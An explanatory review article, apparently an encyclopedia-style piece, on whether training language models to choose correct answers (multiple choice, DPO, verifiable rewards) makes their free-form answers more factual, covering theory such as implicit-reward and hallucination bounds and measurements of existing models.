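# Does training language models to pick the right answer make them write true answers?

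## Choosing an answer and writing one: the tasks and the training methods

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picking one and adding it to the text. It can answer questions in two ways. In a selection task, the model picks from a set of possible answers or judges whether a given answer is correct. In free-form generation, it gets only the question and writes its own answer. Many standard tests for language models are selection tasks because a simple program can grade them, but people who consult a chatbot mostly ask open questions. Models often pick correct answers that they fail to write, which raises the practical question of whether training a model to choose well would also make what it writes more factual.

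### One question in four forms

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. With three wrong options added, the question can take four forms.

| Form | What the model reads | What it must write |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? A. Blur B. Oasis C. Pulp D. Suede | B |
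| True/false | Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Is this statement correct? | True |
| Fill-in-the-blank | The famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club was ____. | Oasis |
| Open | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | Oasis, in any wording |

Blur, Pulp and Suede are distractors, wrong options listed alongside the right one. Putting a distractor into the true/false sentence produces a statement whose correct label is "False".

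Some multiple-choice questions can't be converted into open-ended ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, started with 80,694 multiple-choice questions and used four language models to screen them. A question failed if it made no sense without its options ("which of the following is incorrect"), if an option read "all of the above", or if the open version would have had several good answers. Of these questions, 30,669 passed the screen and 11,842 remained after rewriting and review. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, removed more than half of their questions with a similar filter, and the remaining questions leaned towards science and engineering. Comparisons between formats therefore mostly concern clear questions with a single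 short answer.

Chandak and colleagues also describe the difference between the tasks formally. Each question has a set of correct answers, which may contain many wordings. A model that writes an answer must produce one of these out of everything it could write, while a model that chooses only has to tell one of them apart from a few distractors. It can get the multiple-choice question right by ruling out Blur, Pulp and Suede, even if it would not have come up with Oasis from the question alone.

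### One set of weights, two probabilities

The model's answer depends on P("B" | question, options) when it is given a list of options, and on P("Oasis" | question) when it is given only the question. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both probabilities, but a training step that raises one does not necessarily raise the other. Most of the evidence on the subject is about how far the two change together.

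When an answer has several tokens, the model multiplies their probabilities, or equivalently adds the logarithms:

log P(a | x) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and aⱼ is the answer's j-th token. Researchers can use this sum to make a multiple-choice question more like an open-ended one. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes three layouts. In the cloze layout, the model reads only the question, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the four answer texts. In the multiple-choice layout, the model also reads the labelled options, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the four letters. In the hybrid layout, the model reads the options without labels, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the answer texts.

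The cloze layout resembles generation, but its score penalizes long answers, because each extra token lowers the total log-probability. It also favors texts that are likely whatever the question is. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes this as confusing how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as language, and recommends using letters as a proxy for the answers to avoid the problem. Qian and colleagues list the usual corrections to the cloze score: dividing by the number of characters, or subtracting the log-probability of the answer's text on its own.

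Neither repair fixes the bigger problem, which is that an answer can beat the other options and still be unlikely to be written. Suppose that after the bare question a model gives "Oasis" a probability of 2% and each of the three distractors 0.5%. Oasis has 57% of the probability among the four options, so it wins every time. But when the model writes freely by sampling from its own probabilities, it opens with "Oasis" only about once in fifty attempts, because 96.5% of the probability lies outside the four options, on other bands and other wordings. Chandak and colleagues measured how closely several scoring methods agreed with a rule-based check of what a 7-billion-parameter model actually wrote on competition mathematics problems. They used Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26 and cloze scoring 0.07.

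### Four training signals

Multiple-choice training covers any training whose signal comes from choosing among supplied options. The plainest version is supervised fine-tuning on the correct letter, where the model learns to imitate the answer key:

Loss = −log P("B" | question, options)

The loss decreases as the probability of "B" increases. The word "Oasis" appears in the prompt, but the model does not lower the loss by producing it.

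A second version imitates the text of the correct option:

Loss = −Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

What the model learns depends largely on what x contains. If the options stay in the prompt, the model can lower the loss partly by learning to copy the right line. If they don't, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on open questions, and the distractors are no longer part of the training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that imitation is itself a kind of classification, carried out token by token. But each correct token competes with every other token in the vocabulary, and the loss doesn't single out Blur.

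The choice of target can matter a great deal. *Meta-training with Demonstration Retrieval for Efficient Few-shot Learning* (2023) tried several layouts on questions with eight options. Using the letter as the target scored 15.6. Using the answer's text scored 39.4 with the options inside the question, 82.6 with the options in a separate context field, and 49.8 with no options. These results come from one older set-up, and the 82.6 is partly due to copying, so they give little evidence about knowledge. They do show that "training on multiple choice" can refer to several different procedures.

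Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, brings the distractor back. It works on preference pairs: a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ (Oasis) and a rejected one y⁻ (Blur). A four-option question yields three such pairs. The loss on one pair is

Loss = −log σ( β log [P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)] )

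P₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for more in each update. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log probabilities, so doubling the probability of Oasis while leaving Blur alone gives the same loss as halving Oasis while cutting Blur to a quarter. The second change makes the model better at preferring Oasis to Blur but less likely to write Oasis.

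The fourth signal is a reward. *StructVRM* (2025) states the usual rule for multiple-choice questions: 1 if the final answer matches the key exactly, 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) named the wider method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training maximises

E[ v(x, y) ] − β KL( P ‖ P₀ )

where y is a whole response that the model wrote, v is the check against the key, and the KL term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With exam options supplying the DPO pairs, this is the only one of the four signals under which a model trains on its own text. It may write a page of reasoning before it names a letter, and the reward falls on the entire page. On a four-option question a blind guess earns the reward a quarter of the time, which means the method also reinforces some reasoning that went wrong and landed on the key by luck.

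### Why choices look like a cheap teacher

The usual method for fitting a chatbot to what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Rafailov and colleagues describe in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. The model then writes pairs of responses, people choose between them, and a separate reward model learns to predict the choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This process requires training several models and generating new text throughout the last stage, and it is often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective with a single classification loss on a fixed set of these pairs.

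Researchers generally assume that choices are also cheaper to collect than example answers written by experts. *SuperHF* (2023) makes this argument and notes that the simplest approach, continuing ordinary training on the preferred answers, is well established and stable. It adds that a reward model makes fuller use of the same comparisons, because it can score answers nobody has compared. A survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), found several supervised techniques with results competitive with the full reinforcement-learning procedure.

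Preference learning looks even more attractive for facts, because examiners have already written the questions, the wrong options and the answer keys. MMLU and SuperGPQA, two of the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues drew on, contain 15,908 and 26,529 questions. But the evidence offered for DPO came from controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and none of those tasks tests whether a model can recall a fact. Rafailov and colleagues present preference learning as a way of selecting good behaviour from the wide knowledge a model already has. For example, they say a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it half the time. This gives some reason to hope that preference learning will reduce false statements, but no reason to expect it to add knowledge.

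### Chance level

A model that guesses blindly scores 1/n on questions with n options: 50% on true/false, 25% with four options, 10% with ten. On an open question blind guessing scores close to zero. Raw percentages from different formats are therefore not comparable, and a common correction maps chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for chance, a score of 60% becomes 0.47 on four-option questions and 0.20 on true/false ones. Asking a question several times doesn't rule out lucky guesses. Liu and colleagues count a question as solved in a given format when the model gets at least two of three paraphrases right. A model that guesses independently each time would pass that test 16% of the time with four options and 50% of the time on true/false questions.

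Random guessing is also too low a baseline for multiple-choice scores. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, where chance is 10%. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it scored 83%. Correct options evidently differ from distractors in style or content in ways that a model can learn. Multiple-choice training can reward a model for using these differences, which doesn't help when it has to answer without options.

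### Grading written answers

Written answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice letters. The oldest method, exact match, compares the written answer with a reference string. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) examined 493 cases in which this method failed. In half of them, the answer meant the same as the reference but used different words. In another fifth, the question had a list of valid answers, and in 15% the answer gave a different level of detail. Exact match can also mislead training experiments, because a model that has only learned to reply "Oasis" instead of "That would be Oasis, in Manchester" will show a gain.

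The common remedy is to use a second language model as a judge, which reads the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, then returns a verdict. Chandak and colleagues found that the reference matters more than the judge's size. On the mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge with the reference agreed almost perfectly with the rule-based check (π = 0.97), while a 671-billion-parameter judge without it scored 0.72. On their science and general-knowledge questions, judges without a reference erred mainly by accepting wrong answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies how a judge's own knowledge can still interfere with its use of the reference. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool a judge with vague or multiple answers.

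Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, present SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades, and they estimated that about 3% of the questions were flawed. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the same answers graded ten times and read those that received different grades. The grades varied for approximate numbers (180 stars an hour when the reference answer was 200), correct answers with extra information, and replies that hedged without quite declining to answer. These borderline cases matter when training has changed how a model answers as well as what it knows.

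Long answers need a finer measure, since one paragraph can mix true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into short single-fact statements and computes the share that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. It averages this share over only the prompts that the model answers. The score measures precision (how much of what the model wrote is supported) but not recall (how much of what it should have written is there), so a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining the hard prompts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) finds that most later work on long answers also measures only precision.

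Claim-by-claim scores are noisy too, so a small gain on one is weak evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that two scoring runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time, and that a true claim counts as false when the search finds no support for it. Scoring conventions can also outweigh all other differences. One method's precision was 0.101 when responses without claims counted as zero, and 0.781 when the scorers left them out.

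### Three things "more factual" can mean

A model that writes more correct answers after multiple-choice training may have learned new facts, become better at recalling facts it had already stored, or simply started making fewer false statements. It can learn new facts even when the training target is a single letter, because the question, the options and the answer key together state the fact.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish storage from access using only a model's behaviour. They call a fact *encoded* if the model can reproduce it in at least one setting close to the original source, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. They call it *known* only if the model correctly answers four open questions about it, two in the direction of the source text and two reversed (which band played first at the Boardwalk, and where Oasis played first). A question counts as answered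 correctly if more than half of the gradable responses are correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 Wikipedia facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. For facts of that kind, there is far more to gain from improving access than from adding new facts. The test can overstate how much is stored, because context can also help a model guess, and results may differ for obscure or specialist facts.

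Experiments can be designed to separate these meanings. If the test questions concern facts that appear nowhere in the training questions, a gain cannot come from new facts. The remaining explanations are better access to facts the model already stored, fewer false statements, or a style that the grader scores higher. If the test covers the same facts as the training, all of these explanations are possible, including new facts, unless someone measured what the model had stored before training.

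The easiest way for a model to make fewer false statements is to decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that a model which always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. They argue that ordinary grading encourages guessing, because a correct answer earns one point while an error and a blank both earn nothing. Training on exam questions with no "don't know" option creates the same incentive. In the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined almost none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Their combined scores, which average accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, were close, at 38.4 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Claude. Claude ranks higher if the score is the percentage correct minus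 the percentage wrong, which gives −7.2 for Claude and −22.6 for GPT-4o. Training that made GPT-4o answer correctly, answer incorrectly and decline at Claude's rates would remove two-fifths of its false statements and a quarter of its correct answers.

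## What mathematics says: learning to discriminate need not mean learning to generate

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without getting better at writing right answers. Kalai and colleagues consider poor discrimination instead. They prove that if a calibrated model's probabilities separate true statements from false ones badly, the model must write false statements. Both results measure discrimination by the model's own probabilities. This makes the proofs exact, but they don't cover some common forms of multiple-choice training.

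### A writer's probabilities as a judge

DPO turns a model's probabilities into a score for answers. The score of an answer y to a question x is the *implicit reward*:

r(x, y) = β log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

The score r(x, y) is positive if training has made answer y to prompt x more likely than it was under the starting model P₀, and negative if training has made it less likely. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ). The scores are computed from the same probabilities the model uses to generate text, so DPO trains the model to judge answers and to write them at the same time.

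An *explicit reward model* starts from the same network and can learn from the same pairs with the same loss. It drops the layer that assigns probabilities to tokens, so it can't write, and instead computes a single number from the network's internal representation of the question and answer together. Explicit reward models usually rank unseen answers better than implicit ones. Some researchers suspected that this was because implicit models had to learn to write correct answers in order to rank them, but Razin and colleagues show that this explanation is wrong.

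They call a reward a *verifier with margin δ*, where δ is greater than zero, if for every question x in the task, every correct answer y⁺ and every incorrect answer y⁻,

r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) + δ

This is a demanding standard. A four-option question compares Oasis with three distractors, while a verifier has to rank it above every incorrect string of tokens. Their first theorem is that a model can meet the standard even though, for every question,

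P(correct | x) ≤ P₀(correct | x) · exp(δ/β)

where P(correct | x) is the total probability of writing any correct answer.

The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the starting model's probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), leaving the probabilities of incorrect answers unchanged, and then dividing all the probabilities by their new total so that they sum to 1. The division shifts all rewards for a question by the same amount, so each correct answer's reward is exactly δ higher than each incorrect answer's. Because the new total is greater than 1, no correct answer's probability grows by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

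Suppose the starting model writes a correct answer 0.1% of the time and the margin equals β. The factor is e, about 2.72, so the constructed model writes a correct answer about 0.27% of the time. It still gets the question wrong in more than 99 of 100 attempts, even though it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much training changed an answer's probability, not on how high that probability is. Suppose the starting model gave Oasis a probability of 0.1% and Blur 5%, and training changed these to 0.27% and 4.99%. Oasis gets the higher reward because its probability rose while Blur's fell slightly, but the model still writes Blur about 18 times as often as Oasis.

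The theorem shows only that this can happen. Another model could satisfy the same definition and write correct answers nearly every time, and the proof doesn't describe where ordinary training would end up. The definition also guarantees some improvement. If the probability of every correct answer relative to every incorrect one rises by at least a factor of exp(δ/β), the odds of writing a correct answer rise by at least that factor too. In the example, they go from 1:999 to about 1:368. A margin of 10β would raise the same model's chance of writing a correct answer from 0.1% to about 96%, so a model that satisfies the definition can still generate poorly only if the margin is small compared with β or the starting model hardly ever wrote correct answers. But any margin above zero gives a perfect ranking, so a ranking score doesn't show how large the margin was.

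In practice, preference training also guarantees less than the definition does, because the training pairs compare a correct answer with only a few listed wrong ones. Probability can move to answers outside the pair, and both answers in the pair can become less likely.

A corollary extends the theorem to tasks that get harder as the question gets longer. Razin and colleagues call a model an *efficient generator* if its chance of writing a correct answer shrinks no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in the question's length, so a manageable number of attempts will usually produce one. If the starting model is not an efficient generator, a verifier built from it need not be one either, because multiplying the probability by a constant does not change how fast it shrinks as questions get longer.

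### A model that recognises routes but can't write them

Razin and colleagues tested this on a task where checking is much easier than finding. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route only requires looking up whether each step follows an existing connection, but no known algorithm finds a Hamiltonian cycle in polynomial time for every network that has one.

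They generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks, each with ten points and at least one valid route. Each preference pair contained a valid route and an invalid ordering of the same points. They then trained Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the implicit-reward loss with β = 0.01. The trained model ranked the valid route higher in all training pairs and in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly above the 98.0% of an explicit reward model. When they had it write one route for each training and test network, none of the routes were valid. Other learning rates, values of β and network sizes gave similar results.

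The result of zero rules out useful writing, but not a small improvement. If a network has only one valid route, a random ordering of its ten points matches that route about once in 181,440 attempts, counting any starting point and either direction as a match. Even a tenfold improvement would give only one success in about 18,000 attempts. Each run of the experiment made 1,200, so it would probably still have no successes. The result therefore fits the theorem well but doesn't measure how much the model's writing improved.

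Factual questions also differ from this task in what the prompt provides. The prompt in this task lists every connection in the network, so a model can check a route against it. The question about the Boardwalk club contains nothing to check Oasis against, so a model has to rely on what it learned about the band or the club during earlier training. It needs the same information to judge the answer as to write it. This gives some reason to expect more transfer for facts than for routes, although neither the theorem nor the experiment tests it.

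### Why a lesson can stick to its wording

Razin and colleagues trace the weaker ranking of implicit reward models to the specific tokens in the answers, rather than to a need to learn to write. They calculate how one training step on a pair of answers changes the reward of another answer. For an explicit reward model, the change depends on how closely the internal representation of that answer resembles those of the preferred and rejected answers. For an implicit one, it also depends on which tokens the answers share. An answer that shares tokens with the preferred one tends to gain reward, but one that means the same in different words may gain nothing or even lose reward, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others that fit the same place in a sentence.

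They prove an extreme version of this for a simplified case in which the internal representations stay fixed and every training answer is a single token. Each training step then changes only the output weights of the two tokens in the pair. If two tokens never appeared in the training answers, the difference between their rewards stays at zero no matter how long training lasts, and the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance. Training on "Oasis over Blur" would teach such a model nothing about whether to prefer Queen to Genesis on another question. An explicit reward model can still rank the unseen tokens correctly if its internal representations already separate right answers from wrong ones.

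Real training changes the internal representations too, so Razin and colleagues tested whether the effect persists when all the weights can change. In a controlled experiment, they asked models whether they agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". Averaged over four small models, implicit reward models ranked these answers perfectly on new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", they ranked only 1.9% of pairs correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made them tend to rank paraphrases backwards. Explicit reward models ranked all the paraphrases correctly. The experiment is an extreme case because it used only four wordings for each side.

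A second set of experiments used ordinary preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
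| Mathematics | New answers from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models usually did worse than the explicit models when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. Their accuracy dropped most in mathematics, from 97.2% to near chance on a different dataset. But they did better than the explicit models when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, so sensitivity to wording can't be the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues also expect other factors to matter.

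For written facts, this means preference training on one form of an answer may not carry over to another. A model that learns to prefer "Oasis" as a bare answer may not become more likely to write "The club hosted the first gig by Oasis". The problem may be milder when the answer is a name, since a name offers little room for paraphrase. Razin and colleagues saw an example of this when they read 40 of their machine-written paraphrases. The only one that had changed the meaning was for a question with a unique correct answer, such as the name of a country.

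They also tried a third kind of judge, which is closer to true/false training. The model reads a question and an answer, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the reward is the probability of "Yes". Like the explicit reward model, this judge ranked the paraphrases in the agreement experiment perfectly. But both yes/no training and DPO have a drawback for anyone who wants to improve writing by training on judgements. Yes/no training can teach a judgement that holds when an answer is reworded, but its loss acts on the probability of "Yes", not on the probability of "Oasis" after the bare question. DPO acts directly on the probability of "Oasis", but what the model learns may depend on the wording. The original yes/no method can add a loss term that trains the model to imitate correct answers, so that it keeps its ability to write them.

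### When poor judgement forces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, proves a bound that relates writing to judging in the opposite direction. The bound concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. A revised version of the paper appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

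The set-up divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text contains no errors. The judging task is called "Is it valid?". Half of its examples are valid texts, as frequent as they are in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model never answers "yes" or "no" in words. Instead, its probability for a text counts as a "yes" if it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is

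error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In the version with prompts, it is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so if the correct date and "I don't know" both count as valid, the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. Miscalibration is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

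The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold counts for 1/(2|E|) in the judging task, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the errors in writing. Below the threshold, the misjudged texts are valid ones to which the model gives too little probability, at most |V|/|E| in total. If the model is well calibrated, it gives the whole region below the threshold about as much probability as the training distribution does, and whatever part of that doesn't go to valid texts goes to errors.

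The inequality implies that a calibrated model that writes few errors must also be a good judge, at least on this task, but it doesn't imply that a good judge writes few errors. Three imaginary models that answer birthday questions show the difference. Each question has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, every model must answer, and all three have zero miscalibration as the theorem defines it.

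| What the model does | Errors in judging | Lowest error rate the bound allows | Actual errors in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among all dates for everyone | 50% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Knows half of the birthdays and guesses evenly on the rest | 25% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Splits its probability evenly between the right date and one wrong date for everyone | 0.14% | 0% | 50% |

For the first two models, the bound is almost exact. Moving from the second model to the third cuts judging errors from 25% to 0.14% and lowers the bound to zero, but the model still writes a wrong date half the time. The third model has learned more in one sense, since it has narrowed every birthday down to two candidates. Its remaining confusion between them barely affects the judging errors, because a wrong date picked at random is almost never the other candidate. A multiple-choice question with easy distractors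 has the same weakness.

The result is different when the list of possible answers is short and closed. If every question has exactly one correct answer among at least C choices, and the model cannot decline, Kalai and colleagues obtain a bound without the miscalibration term:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible error rate in judging

The last quantity is the lowest judging error that any model of the given type can reach with the best threshold. With four choices, a lowest judging error of 20% implies that at least 30% of the written answers are wrong. The paper's example is the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model makes the same predictions for both, although one should continue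 with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". Its judging error is 50%, and its writing error is at least 50%.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1. The chance that an answer passes then equals the probability the model assigns to it. If all questions have the same number of choices, the average judging error over all thresholds is exactly proportional to the error rate in writing. On that stricter measure, the second and third birthday models would have about the same error, as they do when they write. A judging score is therefore more informative about writing if it reflects how much probability the model puts on the right answer as well as whether that answer clears one convenient threshold.

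### Calibration and the limits of the floor

Miscalibration matters especially for multiple-choice training because this training usually happens after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining keeps miscalibration small. If the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would lower the training loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment will tend to make it. Later training with preferences or rewards has a different objective. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

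Once a model is poorly calibrated, the bound may no longer imply that it makes errors. A model that always replies "I don't know" can avoid errors even if it can't tell a true date from a false one. This is consistent with the bound because the model is severely miscalibrated compared with training text that usually gives a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations, their term for plausible falsehoods, as inevitable only for models straight after pretraining. They also argue that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. So a fall in false statements after further training doesn't show that the model has become better at judging facts.

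For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound implies that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. This ignores miscalibration and terms that are small for large datasets with many possible wrong answers. The share of facts seen once estimates how much the model has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

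In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of this prediction with simple models that predict each word or phrase from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts and varied how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. Across their experiments, which also included fine-tuned language models, this cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The models made fewer errors because they concentrated on facts they had already learned well, not because they learned new ones.

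### What the proofs leave to experiment

Neither line of theory covers the simplest form of multiple-choice training, in which a model is given four options and outputs "B". In principle, a flexible enough network could get the multiple-choice question right and its open version wrong, or the reverse. Because both versions use the same weights, a training step that raises the probability of "B" might strengthen a stored link between the club and the band, which would also help with the open question. Or it might only change how the model processes lists of options. No proof shows which happens, and the result may differ between facts that rarely appeared in training and facts the model has learned well.

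*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments with invented facts in which the gap between judging and writing was robust only within a certain range of exposure to the facts. An earlier evaluation had found no such gap for the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The later experiments suggest this may be because a model has seen those facts so often that it can write them about as well as it can recognise them. Training on choices would then have little to transfer.

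## Measurements of existing models: how often they recognise an answer they do not write

Several research groups have measured how well existing models choose and write answers without further training. Two early studies are known for finding that models judge poorly, but most newer studies find that models can recognise good answers they failed to write. Much of this conflict comes from differences in which wrong answers the models had to reject and what the researchers compared the scores with.

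### Two early studies of weak judgement

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people in the summer of 2023. They used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. In the writing version of each task, crowd workers judged whether a response was correct. In the choosing version, the model or person had to pick the reference answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models wrote better than people but chose worse, and on 7 both did.

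This result is easy to misread as saying that models write better than they choose. The hypothesis that West and colleagues tested is about the difference between models and people:

g(person) = g(model) ⇒ u(person) − u(model) > ε

Here g is the score for writing, u is the score for choosing and ε is a margin. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable answers 80% of the time, but the person chooses correctly 98% of the time and the model 88%. The hypothesis would hold even though the model also chooses better than it writes. The writing tasks were also graded more leniently than the choosing tasks, because crowd workers could accept any sensible continuation of a conversation, but only one option on the list counted as correct. Most of the tasks supplied a passage or a conversation to work from, so we can learn little from them about recalling facts.

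The study also tested GPT-4 on XSUM, a dataset of news articles with short summaries. GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the distractors were summaries of other articles. With hard distractors, its accuracy fell to 19%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. To make the hard distractors, the researchers replaced up to two names or other details in the source with others from the same document, then had GPT-4 write from the altered version. The human-written summary therefore competed with three texts in GPT-4's own style. That may be why GPT-4 did worse than chance, although the researchers point to the length and difficulty of the responses.

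Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, dropped the human baseline and had each model judge its own answers. The model wrote several answers to each question, and the researchers graded one at random to get its writing score. They then showed the model all of its answers, asked it to choose the best, and graded its choice. Both scores come from the same set of answers, so the difference between them measures only the effect of the model's judgement.

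They tested 14 models on mathematics word problems, trivia, questions built around misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and instruction following. The table gives some of the results, in per cent, for the two tasks that come closest to testing factual accuracy.

| Model | TriviaQA, random answer | TriviaQA, chosen answer | TruthfulQA, random answer | TruthfulQA, chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 37.1 | 20.2 | 30.5 | 25.8 |
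| Llama-2 70B | 53.2 | 56.4 | 28.9 | 29.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.8 | 55.4 | 61.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.1 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 79.1 |

Jiang and colleagues report no significant advantage for choosing in 54 of 56 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama-2 70B and GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, and both advantages were small. Across all 14 models, choosing lowered the TriviaQA score by an average of 1.0 point, but without Llama-2 7B the average is a gain of 0.2 points. Four of the strongest models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and the two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3, gained slightly from choosing on nearly every task.

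A model can judge answers fairly well and still gain this little, because choosing only helps when its answers differ in quality. Suppose a model writes four answers to each of 100 questions. On 50 questions all four are right, on 35 all four are wrong, and on the other 15 two are right and two are wrong. Picking at random scores 57.5% on average, and a perfect judge scores 65%. A judge that picks correctly on 10 of the 15 mixed questions, or two-thirds of them, scores 60%, only 2.5 points above random. The researchers sampled at a low temperature, which favours a model's most probable answers, so mixed sets were probably less common than they would have been at a higher temperature.

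The design also can't detect the kind of recognition that matters most here. If all four of the model's answers are wrong, the right answer isn't among the options, so the model has no chance to pick it. The study is therefore good evidence that a model of that generation could not improve much by choosing among its own answers, but weak evidence about whether it would recognise the right answer if it were shown it.

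### Putting the truth on the list

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested recognition more directly. Their benchmark has 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, with answers taken from texts of the period. A typical question asks how an American religious magazine of 1903 would have described the fate of the soul after death. Models first wrote their own answers. When an answer scored below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers asked the same model to choose between it and the true answer.

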